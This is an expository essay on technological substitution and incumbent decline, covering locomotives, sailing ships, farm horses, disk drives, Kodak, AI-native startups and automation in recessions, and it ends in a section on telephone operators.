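Production lists and farm censuses often show, to within a few years, when one technology replaced another. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used industrial records to argue that a new technology's share follows the logistic curve described earlier as it replaces an old one. Their cases included margarine replacing butter and synthetic fibres replacing natural ones. They assumed that both technologies meet the same need, that the new one eventually takes the whole market, and that its growth advantage s stays constant.

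Under those assumptions, a single number can describe the pace, and Fisher and Pry used the takeover time, which is how long the new technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market. It equals ln(81)/s, or about 4.4/s. They reported that the curve fitted a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well".

Like Christensen's examples, the fitted cases do not show how often challengers succeed, because the model leaves out those that never reach a few percent of the market and those that stall halfway. The steam traction engine was one such failure on American farms. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, the engines weighed more than 30,000 pounds, got stuck in all but the driest soils and were in constant danger of exploding. Annual production rose from under 2,000 in the 1890s to around 4,000 after 1900, but the total power of farm animals grew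 much faster. Substitutions can also reverse. Americans, for example, now eat more butter than margarine again.

Sales of an old technology can collapse suddenly, causing a crisis for its manufacturer, even while the share of people using it declines smoothly. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, built a simulation in which people who replace old equipment buy the best technology then available. When a new technology takes off in the simulation, sales of the old one drop abruptly, although many people still own it. Dattee and colleagues point to similar drops in sales of memory chips and in the change from VHS to DVD.

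### Steam locomotives

In *The end of the line*, the palaeontologists Strotz and Lieberman (2023) use the steam locomotive to work out what competitive exclusion should look like in a fossil record. They chose it because they could rule out most other causes of its disappearance. Engineers still know how to build steam locomotives, coal stayed plentiful and its real price did not rise, and railways carried more freight than before. But electric locomotives, diesel locomotives and motor vehicles could do the same work more cheaply.

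The data came from Locobase, a database of about 16,000 designs that covers almost every steam locomotive ever built. Strotz and Lieberman used each design's tractive effort, the maximum force it can pull a train with. For every year from 1829, when Stephenson's *Rocket* appeared, to 1964, they calculated the average, highest, lowest and most common tractive effort among the designs. They then applied a statistical procedure that finds the years in which a trend changes slope, without giving it the dates when the rivals arrived.

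The procedure identified 1881 and 1945 as breakpoints in average pulling force. Before 1881, the average moved like a random walk, with no consistent direction from year to year. Any rise came from designs becoming more varied, because their pulling force could increase but could not fall below a certain minimum.

After 1881, both the average and the maximum rose steeply. Strotz and Lieberman link the change to electric traction, which they date from the opening that year of a tramway in Gross-Lichterfelde, near Berlin. Electric trains took over suburban routes where a weak locomotive was enough, while demand grew for heavy freight and fast trains between cities. Steam designs moved towards the heavy work, where they still had an advantage.

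There was a physical limit to how large and powerful locomotives could become. By the First World War, the most powerful ones pulled harder than the couplings could withstand, and the largest had trouble fitting through tunnels. Some were usable only after their owners split them into two engines. Maximum power peaked during the war, when the United States government took over the railways and restricted builders to smaller designs.

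Light work had remained a refuge throughout, since the pulling force of the weakest designs stayed at about the same low level. This minimum began to rise in 1921, when rail passenger numbers fell sharply in North America and Europe as more people used motor vehicles. New highways soon let them drive between cities in all weathers. The average and the most common pulling force fell after 1945, when railways switched to diesel. Commercial diesel locomotives had existed since 1925, but wartime production controls and petroleum shortages had delayed their spread.

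Strotz and Lieberman turned this history into three zones.

| Zone | Pattern among the incumbent's designs | Steam locomotives |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The average drifts, with no direct competitor | 1829–1881 |
| Danger | The average moves in one direction and the maximum nears a limit, but the minimum is stable | 1881–1921 |
| Extinction | The minimum moves too, so competition affects the whole range | From 1921 |

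In the danger zone, the incumbent can still survive if it keeps a refuge or finds a new role. Strotz and Lieberman consider extinction inevitable once the minimum moves, although builders kept producing new steam designs for another four decades. If Strotz and Lieberman are right, steam carried an extinction debt throughout those decades.

Economic depressions lowered the average and both world wars raised it sharply, but each effect was brief. During the Second World War, high demand for transport and a shortage of petroleum caused a surge in steam production. Production returned to its pre-war level when the fighting ended and then almost ceased, so the war had only delayed steam's decline.

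The case for diesel's role after 1945 is strong, but the 1881 break is harder to interpret. A single tramway could hardly have changed what builders across Europe and North America designed that same year. The average also did not change slope when the other two rivals arrived. Strotz and Lieberman date those arrivals to the first mass-produced car in 1901 and the first commercial diesel locomotive in 1925. Stronger rails and growing freight traffic would have favoured more powerful locomotives even without electric competition.

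The evidence for pure drift before 1881 also looks too strong. Strotz and Lieberman compared a random walk without a trend to one with a trend, and the version without a trend received all the statistical support, to three decimal places. But that version is the other one with its trend set to zero, so adding a trend cannot make the fit worse. The penalty for the extra parameter is small, and with about 50 years of data, the model with a trend should still receive at least a quarter of the support. A figure of zero suggests a problem with the fitting, so locomotives may already have been growing steadily more powerful before they had an electric rival.

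The 1921 break depends on the weakest design in each year. If builders introduce fewer designs, the weakest one tends to be stronger by chance, just as the shortest of five people is usually taller than the shortest of fifty. The figures also give a one-off design the same weight as one built in large numbers.

The main limitation is that Strotz and Lieberman drew the zones from this one case rather than testing them on it. They describe the case as extreme because rival locomotives carried the same traffic on the same tracks and steam had no other role to move into. They found a similar pattern in the body sizes of the Borophaginae, an extinct subfamily of North American dogs, but say that the data for a wider test do not yet exist. Lieberman still hopes to use the zones to identify living species at risk. In *Extinction of steam locomotives derails assumptions about biological evolution*,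 Lynch (2023) reports Lieberman's view that a group that starts adapting in one direction may be under pressure from something else.

### Do old technologies improve because they are under threat?

Historians of technology have a similar idea, the "sailing-ship effect". De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle*, define it as the deliberate improvement of an old technology when a competing one emerges. The name comes from the 19th century, when sailing ships kept improving while steamships spread. The economist Hatton, who has studied voyages to colonial Australia, cites a 1956 article in which the historian Graham found that the sailing ship was at its height between 1850 and 1875. Steamships did not eclipse it until the 1880s.

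Sailing ships lasted this long despite being much slower than steamships. Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025), in *From Sail to Steam*, compiled records of nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 and estimated that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 percent. But Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, note that speed mattered less to merchant fleets than cheap and reliable transport.

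Some improvements in sailing ships came before steamships were competing on the oceans, so they could not have been a response to steam. Kelly and Ó Gráda, in *Speed Under Sail During the Early Industrial Revolution*, used daily log entries from 1750 to 1850 to compare the speeds of ships in similar winds. British navy and East India Company ships became considerably faster after the 1770s, first because shipbuilders covered their hulls with copper and later, probably, because of better sails and rigging.

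Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, concluded from shipping data and a review of maritime history that merchant sailing ships modernised before steam became an effective competitor. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples of the effect and found it in neither. De Liso and colleagues (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, disagree about the original case, reporting a new statistical analysis in which the effect appears.

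Whether a study finds a link between the development of old and new technologies can depend on the statistical method. Damásio and Mendonça studied the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. Using a standard linear test, they found no link in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and fitted a model that allows non-linear links. Past growth in steamship size now helped predict growth in sailing ship size, but the reverse link was not statistically significant.

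Damásio and Mendonça conclude that sail followed steam. But their model estimated a larger influence of sail on steam (7.1) than of steam on sail (5.5). The larger estimate was less precise, but that does not establish that the influence ran only from steam to sail. Average size is also a poor measure of improvement. If small sailing ships lost their cargoes to steam first, the average size of the remaining sailing ships would rise even if nobody built a better one.

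The evidence for a deliberate response is therefore weak. The early gains in speed show that a technology can improve for decades without a serious rival, so improvement in one respect is not a reliable sign that it is under threat from one. American farm horses were also becoming heavier and stronger through selective breeding before tractors arrived. Once tractors arrived, horses stayed competitive because they became cheaper.

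### Horses, tractors and farm prices

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. The number of tractors reached about one million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960. Horse numbers fell sooner off the farm, where horses competed with cars and lorries, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

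Olmstead and Rhode also estimated how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors. The second row of the table shows the growth rate of the tractor's odds, calculated from their figures. This rate would be constant if Fisher and Pry's model held exactly.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors' share of pulling power | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Yearly growth in odds over the previous decade | – | 19% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

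The average rate over the 40 years implies a takeover time of 32 years, which is close to what happened. The model would have been less useful to a forecaster in 1930, because growth in the odds slowed by almost half over the next decade.

Horses and tractors coexisted for so long partly because early tractors could do only some of the work. They ploughed well but were too heavy and too low to cultivate between rows of growing corn or cotton. In the mid-1920s, manufacturers introduced general-purpose tractors that could do that job. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors suitable for hauling. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Tractors took over the remaining work one task at a time, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

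Falling prices also kept horses in use. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed became cheaper too, partly because of tractors. In 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland. As tractors replaced them, farmers could use that land to grow food for people, and the extra output pushed down crop prices, including the price of feed.

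The South adopted tractors late. In the northern plains and western Midwest, from Kansas to the Dakotas and Minnesota, 27 percent of farms had a tractor in 1930. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 2 percent did, and the share did not pass 27 percent until the early 1950s. Southern farms were often small, and their owners needed workers at harvest to pick cotton, so a tractor saved them less. Southern farmers could also buy horses cheaply, which helps explain the delay. Farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of their horses, and some Californian dealers who had accepted horses in part payment for tractors shipped the animals south.

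Breeders gave up on the horse long before most farmers did. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, and found that a lasting 10 percent fall in this ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to all horses and mules, by about 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, the number of licensed breeding males in six important states was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. The Department of Agriculture warned in 1931 that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million young animals needed each year.

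Horses can work for many years, so their number fell slowly, and a count of working horses alone would have missed most of the change. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. From the mid-1920s, tractors supplied at least 70 percent of the new power that farmers acquired each year, except in the worst years of the Depression, yet animals still provided 60 percent of all pulling power in 1930.

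When farm prices crashed in 1920 and 1921, tractor sales fell drastically. Ford then cut the price of its small tractor, the Fordson, from $625 to $395 in 1922, and its sales boomed. In the slump of 1929 to 1933, manufacturers barely lowered their prices while other prices fell, so tractors became more expensive in real terms. Fewer farmers bought them, and horse breeding recovered slightly in the mid-1930s. White notes that tractor sales then grew rapidly even though the Depression continued. He thinks they would have peaked well before 1951 if the government had not limited production during the Second World War.

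During the slump of the early 1920s, low farm prices and competition from tractors both reduced the value of horses, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall in breeding. Breeders had also cut back when horse prices dropped in the mid-1890s, but horse numbers later rose to their 1918 peak. After the 1920s, horse numbers never recovered, which suggests that the tractor was the lasting cause.

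### Leontief's comparison of workers with horses

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would reduce and then eliminate the role of human labour, as tractors had done with horses. Horse prices support part of this comparison. Workers can sometimes keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, and falling prices similarly delayed the displacement of horses, especially in the South, but did not prevent it. Once a horse sold for less than it cost to raise, breeders had little reason to raise another.

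Critics object that people have options that horses lacked. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) that people have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people can own machines and vote on how society shares the gains.

The tractor displaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had saved labour equivalent to 1.7 million workers, about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. According to Steckel and White, the number of people working on farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later. Many of those who left found jobs in manufacturing and services, but horses had no such alternative because motor vehicles had already taken over their work in towns.

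The workers did better because the rest of the economy still needed people. The critics' argument depends on this remaining true. The tractor is weak evidence that it will, because tractors could do only a narrow range of work. A machine that learned new tasks as quickly as people did would remove the advantage Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

The comparison with horses is weaker as a prediction about population. Breeders decided how many horses to raise by comparing prices with costs, but parents do not decide how many children to have based on the wages those children might earn. If demand for human work collapsed, people would first lose pay and bargaining power. Horses survived as a species, and the United States had 5.3 million in 1999. Almost all were kept for recreation, and their number depended on how many their owners wanted.

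## Studies of established firms overtaken by newer ones

An established firm can start making the product that threatens it, but many well-run firms have done so late or not at all. Researchers disagree about whether these firms were unable to change, misjudged the threat, or had good reasons to wait.

### Why able firms adapt slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that slowness comes from the same qualities that help organisations survive. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability depends on routines that staff repeat year after year, which are hard to change. Competition therefore tends to remove flexible but erratic organisations and leave those with high "structural inertia".

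Whether a firm is inert depends on how fast its industry changes. A firm that needs three years to reorganise can keep up with an industry that changes every 30 years but not with one that changes every two. Reorganising is also risky, because a firm that replaces its core routines loses the reliability that protected it and becomes almost as likely to fail as a new firm. If Hannan and Freeman are right, industries change mainly because old firms close and new ones open.

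Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, trace the problem to a firm's knowledge of how a product's parts fit together. An architectural innovation changes that arrangement but not the parts. Firms organize their departments and communication around the existing arrangement, so they struggle to notice when their knowledge of it has become useless. In the 1970s, engineers at Kasper Instruments examined a Canon aligner, a machine for printing circuit patterns on silicon, and dismissed it as a copy of their own, missing that Canon had changed how the parts worked together. Kasper soon lost its lead. *The Other Disruption* reports that the aligner industry went through four waves of architectural innovation while prices stayed stable, so cheap products for undemanding customers were not the cause.

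Internal politics can also hold a firm back. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* describes an argument by Dow and Perotti that a market leader's comfortable position lets groups opposed to change resist it in damaging ways. Managers who expect this may put off a transformation until the firm's survival depends on it, when the firm may have little money left for it.

### Disk drives and the customers who did not want them

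Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied disk drives because the industry changed so quickly. He compiled the specifications of every model introduced between 1975 and 1994. Of the 17 firms making drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry during those years, and 109 of them failed.

The loss rate was 94 percent for the original firms and 84 percent for the newcomers, many of which had fewer years in which to fail. An individual newcomer was not much safer than an original firm. Newcomers came to dominate the industry partly because there were so many of them.

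In Christensen's data, established firms led every change that improved the drives their customers already bought, including difficult ones. The data therefore did not support his first suspicion, that technology had moved too fast for the leaders. IBM and its main rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, which read and write data more densely. Of about 60 firms that entered between 1982 and 1986, only four used these heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

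The leading drive makers fell behind when drives became smaller. In 1981, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at $50 each, while a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 each. Minicomputer makers, who bought 8-inch drives, had no reason to switch. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the new desktop computers.

Small drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew in the older markets. Around 1980, the largest of the new 8-inch drives held 40 megabytes, and mainframe makers wanted at least 300. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40 percent a year, while that of a typical mainframe's drives grew by 15 percent. At those rates, 8-inch drives would meet a typical mainframe's needs after about ten years. They were in use in the cheaper mainframes by the mid-1980s, and every maker of 14-inch drives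 eventually left the industry. Two-thirds of those makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest did so about two years after the newcomers.

A firm can develop a product early and still be late to sell it, as Seagate was. In early 1985, Seagate made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, and its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. Its customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes, but the prototype offered 20 at a higher cost per megabyte. Managers lowered their sales forecasts and cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mostly to Compaq for portable and compact computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate entered the market in early 1988, after the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of the drives.

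The next reduction in size had the opposite result. A newcomer called Prairietek announced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and captured nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner, by then an established maker, announced its own in early 1990 and held 95 percent of the market by the end of that year. Prairietek declared bankruptcy in 1991. Conner already sold to laptop makers, who wanted smaller drives.

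This contrast is good evidence for Christensen's explanation. If established firms had simply struggled to redesign drives, as Henderson and Clark's theory might suggest, Conner should have had as much trouble as Seagate. However, Christensen sorted the technologies into "sustaining" and "disruptive" after he knew who had won. The sorting can only help predict outcomes if someone can do it beforehand, by asking whether a firm's current customers want the new product.

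### How much of the delay was a choice

An established firm may also wait because a new product would take sales from its old one, which economists call cannibalisation. Suppose a new drive would earn $8 million a year but cost its maker $5 million in lost sales of older drives. The maker gains $3 million by introducing it, while a newcomer with no older drives gains the full $8 million. But an incumbent also has a reason to move early, since this can leave too little profit for others to enter, an effect known as pre-emption.

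Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these forces in the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes competed for use in desktop computers. As his 2013 draft details, Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, then used this to calculate what each firm could earn against any given set of competitors. Next, he found the adoption costs that would best explain which firms adopted the new drive and when. Finally, he simulated the industry again with each force removed in turn.

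The table shows the draft's results. The gap is the difference between the percentage of newcomers and the percentage of incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulated industry | Adoption gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Equal adoption costs for both groups | 51.7 |

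Removing cannibalisation cut the adoption gap between incumbents and newcomers by about half, and the published paper raised the estimate of its contribution to at least 57 percent. Pre-emption and lower costs pushed incumbents to adopt sooner, so neither explains the delay. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been 59 percent wider. Incumbents paid less than half as much as newcomers to adopt, which counts against the idea that they were slow because change was harder for them.

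Igami notes, however, that most of a newcomer's cost was the price of entering the industry, which it could recover by selling the firm. If that price is excluded, newcomers may have been better than incumbents at developing the new drive itself.

The model also explains why a late incumbent might give up. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting the new drive in a given year peaked at 37 percent around 1988, then fell to 1 percent, because about a dozen firms were already making 3.5-inch drives and one more could expect little profit. In *Disruptive Timing*, a more general model of such contests, a newcomer's choice of when to enter can likewise delay or prevent the incumbent's response.

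Igami's estimate cannot show whether managers misjudged the market. His model assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would change, so it cannot represent a misjudgement like Seagate's. Any delay caused by such errors would be counted as part of the estimated costs or the effect of cannibalisation. The draft also gives no margins of error for the adoption costs.

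A case study can show what managers knew and why they acted as they did, as Christensen's interviews did for Seagate, but not how often other firms behave the same way. An industry estimate covers firms that succeeded as well as those that failed, and it can measure how much each cause contributed. But it can only divide the outcome among the causes its author included.

### Disruptions that did not fit, and assets that kept their value

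In King and Baatartogtokh's survey of experts, few of Christensen's own examples fully matched his theory. The element most often missing was overshoot, or improvement beyond what customers need. Asked whether surgery had overshot, one health care expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Overall, the experts saw overshoot in only 17 of the 77 cases.

Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that the survey took the theory very literally. The objection has some merit, because requiring overshoot limits full matches to 17. Without that requirement, up to 47 cases could fit, though the published counts do not show how many would. The survey's evidence for any single case is also thin. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, it drew on 79 experts, or about one per case, so there was little chance to check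 whether experts agreed.

The survey also found other reasons incumbents lost. In at least 40 percent of cases, a change such as new railways or the internet made large-scale operation more profitable, leaving room for fewer firms. In at least 30 percent, so many newcomers tried new business models that some were bound to find a better one than the few incumbents did. The disk-drive counts fit this explanation well.

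Some incumbents had good reasons not to compete with newer firms. A traditional airline, for example, would have needed different aircraft, staff and airports to copy a low-cost rival. One researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that firms with the right capabilities tended to adopt a new technology, while weaker ones collected what profit they could from the old market. A firm that runs down its old business in this way loses its position, but its managers may have made the best choice for its owners.

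Incumbents can also survive with an inferior product. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) followed makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through three radical changes of technology. Incumbents' new machines performed worse than newcomers', even though Tripsas's interviews with managers and engineers suggested that incumbents invested at least as much in each new generation (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014, *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*).

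Specialised complementary assets protected these firms. These are things other than the technology itself that a firm needs to profit from it. Typefaces are an example, because printers still needed them after new typesetting machines made the old ones obsolete. In an interview with UC Santa Barbara, Tripsas recalls finding that one typesetter maker, Mergenthaler Linotype, was licensing fonts that dated from the 1800s to a software company.

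Wu and colleagues argue that firms also prefer new technologies that use such assets, even when another technology is more promising. When the cash-register maker NCR moved into computers in the 1950s, its salespeople found binary arithmetic intimidating, so the company redesigned a machine to use decimals. Polaroid spent 42 percent of its research budget on digital imaging in 1989, but it wanted a digital camera that would print on its own instant film. It went bankrupt in 2001. Cannibalisation, which can explain why a firm invests too little in a new technology, cannot explain heavy investment in the wrong version of it.

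### Did a crisis cause the loss or reveal it?

Two well-known cases differ in how losing a market related to running out of money. In the United States, General Motors' diesel division displaced the three big builders of steam locomotives, Baldwin, the American Locomotive Company (Alco) and Lima. Kodak and Fujifilm both lost their film business to digital cameras.

| | Steam locomotive builders | Kodak | Fujifilm |
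|---|---|---|---|
| First rival product on sale | 1925 | About 1990 | About 1990 |
| Peak in sales of the old product | Before 1920 | About 2000 | About 2000 |
| Rival product overtakes the old one | Early 1950s | About 2003 | About 2003 |
| Financial crisis | Baldwin bankrupt in 1935 | Bankrupt in 2012 | None comparable |

Baldwin went bankrupt long before diesels took over, when few American railways were using them for main-line trains. Orders for locomotives had collapsed in the Depression, and Baldwin had moved all its production into an enormous factory that it could not fill. Its chairman had predicted in 1930 that steam would dominate until at least 1980.

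Baldwin emerged from bankruptcy in 1938, a year before General Motors sent a diesel freight locomotive on a demonstration tour of American railways. During the Second World War, government controls largely restricted Baldwin and Alco to steam locomotives and small diesels for shunting, while General Motors, their main rival, went on building freight diesels, which gave it a lead. Baldwin stopped making locomotives in 1956.

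Unlike Baldwin, Alco got through the Depression without going bankrupt, and it had helped build the first commercial diesel locomotive in 1925. It still lost most of the market to General Motors and stopped making locomotives in 1969. Baldwin's bankruptcy may have contributed to its earlier exit, but it can't have been the main reason that both firms lost.

The Depression may also have helped General Motors, whose profits from cars could pay for expansion when locomotive sales could not. The company had bought its diesel business in 1930 and began building a locomotive factory near Chicago in 1935, the year Baldwin went bankrupt. The car profits resemble the outside supply of seed in Catford and colleagues' model.

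Kodak had already lost to its competitors before its financial crisis revealed it. Kodak engineers built the first digital camera in 1975, and Wu and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of the company's patents concerned digital technology by the early 1990s. One of its main products was the Photo CD, a disc for storing scans of pictures that customers had taken on film. The Photo CD kept film and photo laboratories in business as long as people wanted film. Demand for film began to fall around 2000, and Kodak lost money in every year but one from 2005 to 2011. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

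The 2008 recession cannot have caused Kodak's decline, because film sales and then profits had already fallen. Fujifilm survived both the recession and the collapse in film sales because it had other businesses. It had partly diversified before the crisis, taking majority ownership of Fuji Xerox, a large maker of copiers and printers, in 2001, whereas Kodak had spun off its chemicals business in 1994.

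King and Baatartogtokh give Bethlehem Steel as another example of a firm weakened by old obligations, because its shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees. The date of a bankruptcy depends heavily on a firm's debts and pensions, so it is a poor guide to when a rival took its market. Four or five companies are too few to establish how often a crisis causes displacement, but they show that a bankruptcy can come well before a firm loses its market, long afterward or not at all.

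### Startups built around AI

Most current evidence on AI-native firms, which build their products or operations around AI, concerns young companies. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native startups with others of the same industry and age. It covers American startups that received their first venture funding between 2020 and 2024, along with companies from the startup programme Y Combinator.

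The AI-native startups had 25 percent fewer employees than the comparison group. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. Their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. Kim and Koning found that investors valued the two groups about equally, which implies roughly a third more value per employee at the AI-native startups. But valuations reflect what investors expect, and enthusiasm for AI could have raised them.

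The finding that AI startups have smaller staffs depends on how the researchers measure the use of AI. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that startups with AI built into their products employed about ten fewer people than comparable ones. In Kim and Koning's study, another measure of AI use did not predict a smaller staff once they controlled for other differences. Founders who choose AI products may also prefer small teams of engineers for other reasons, so the comparison does not show that AI caused the whole difference.

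A larger study supports the same conclusion. Abhinav Gupta, Elena Simintzi and colleagues analyzed nearly 95,000 American startups and found that generative AI let startups raise money and reach important milestones with fewer workers, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. Investors had previously treated hiring as a sign that a startup was succeeding.

In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (March 2026), Peter Walker of Carta, a company that manages share ownership for startups, reports that AI-native startups are growing faster with fewer staff but spending as much as ever or more. He explains that money they once spent on wages now goes to AI companies to pay for using their models. If so, the startups' advantage over other firms lies more in speed than in cost, and it could shrink or grow with the price of AI.

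None of these studies measures whether AI-native startups are taking customers from established firms. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg described leaner startups and flatter organisations at the end of October 2026, but no large effects yet on employment or market structure. In their theoretical model, human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed human-AI firms, but can change suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones.

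A better test would compare the sales of established firms in markets that AI-native startups have entered with their sales in similar markets that the startups have not entered. The startups' success in new markets would be weaker evidence, because newcomers can dominate a new market without taking sales from established firms. In 1995, for example, newcomers controlled 98 percent of the market for the 1.8-inch disk drive, which was used early on mainly in portable heart monitors and has since been discontinued.

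## Employment data on automation in recessions and in normal times

Firms can gradually replace people with machines while staying in business (within-firm displacement), or firms that rely on people can lose their market to firms that rely on machines (between-firm displacement). A recession could speed up the first process by pushing surviving firms to reorganise, and the second by closing firms that had not reorganised.

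Most of the evidence concerns routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, in which people follow set procedures. Most of these jobs require mid-level skills and offer mid-level pay. American data suggested that they disappeared in bursts, although economists had long assumed that machines replaced them gradually.

### Why a downturn might speed up automation

Reorganising a workplace reduces output, because staff cannot do their usual work while managers install equipment and change procedures. When orders are plentiful, the firm loses sales as a result. In a slump, it could not have sold much of the lost output anyway. Managers also focus more on efficiency when sales stop growing, and they find dismissals easier to justify. A firm might therefore put off automation for years and then do it all at once in a slump.

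Jaimovich and Siu found that 88 percent of job losses in routine occupations since the mid-1980s occurred around recessions, as Hershbein and Kahn (2016) report in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* Middle-skill jobs were also the only ones that did not return once output recovered, a pattern economists call a jobless recovery.

But a steady rate of automation could produce the same figures. Suppose machines eliminate 1 percent of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1 percent in each of nine good years and removes 9 percent in the tenth. Routine employment then stays flat for nine years, falls by about 10 percent in the recession, and never recovers, even though automation did not speed up. To test whether recessions accelerate automation, researchers need to compare places where a recession was severe with places it barely affected.

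### Job advertisements after 2008

Hershbein and Kahn tested whether employers' requirements rose more in American metropolitan areas where the recession of 2007 to 2009 did more damage to employment. They measured how requirements in each area had changed since 2007, using 87 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market research firm, had collected the advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites.

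In hard-hit areas, job advertisements became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and about 3 points more likely to ask for cognitive and computer skills. Most of the increase came from employers raising their requirements within the same occupations.

Sasser Modestino and colleagues, using a different version of the same data, argued that employers became choosier because so many skilled people were looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn reply that the higher requirements lasted through 2015, by which time most measures of the local job markets had returned to normal. The increase did fade in some low-skilled occupations, so choosiness probably explains part of it. In the published version of their study (2018), Hershbein and Kahn add that the effects were strongest in routine office-type occupations, where wages also rose relative to other jobs. Employers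 only taking advantage of a surplus of applicants would have had little reason to pay more.

The evidence linking this change to machines is less direct. Among publicly traded firms, those that raised their job requirements most also added more capital, such as equipment. But the advertisements don't show what the equipment did, and Hershbein and Kahn count work sent abroad as part of the same change. Requirements rose both at firms that had advertised in 2007 and at firms that had not, which suggests the recession sped up change within firms and between them.

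### The same test in 17 countries

Other rich countries also lost middle-skill jobs to technology. If recessions generally concentrate these losses, recoveries in those countries should have become jobless too. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) looks for this pattern in 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries in 17 countries, including the United States.

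In the United States, employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after the low point of recessions before 1990, but by just under 1 percent after recessions since then. Across all 17 countries, hours worked did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985, even though GDP did.

Graetz and Michaels also scored each industry by how routine its work was. Finance and retail scored high, while agriculture and education scored low. If computers had made recoveries jobless, routine industries should have started to recover more slowly than others after 1985. The table shows how growth in hours changed after 1985 for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average. A negative number means that its growth in hours fell relative to other industries.

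| Change in yearly growth of hours, in percentage points | All 17 countries | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recession year | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| First year of recovery | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Second year of recovery | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Only the American figure for the first year of recovery is clearly different from zero. The margin of error for all 17 countries is small enough to rule out an average effect close to that size. The American industry data begin in the late 1970s, so the American estimate compares only a handful of recessions.

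Routine industries already lost more hours than others in recessions before 1986. Some of the clustering that Jaimovich and Siu found may therefore occur because these industries sell goods and services that people buy less of in any recession.

One result from Graetz and Michaels fits the downturn theory better. Industries where computing and communications equipment made up the largest share of capital added hours more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second. But Graetz and Michaels also found that the use of this equipment, like that of other capital, grows faster in booms than in slumps. Firms may therefore reorganise during a recession around machines they bought earlier, but they generally do not delay buying machines until a recession.

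Graetz and Michaels suggest that the American pattern may reflect weaker unions, longer unemployment benefits during recessions, or differences in how American firms adopt technology. The 2007–2009 recession probably sped up the loss of routine work in the United States. But middle-skill jobs also disappeared in other countries without jobless recoveries, so the displacement did not depend on such recoveries.

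### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 2 percent of American working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began giving customers dial telephones, which controlled automatic switches at the exchange. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

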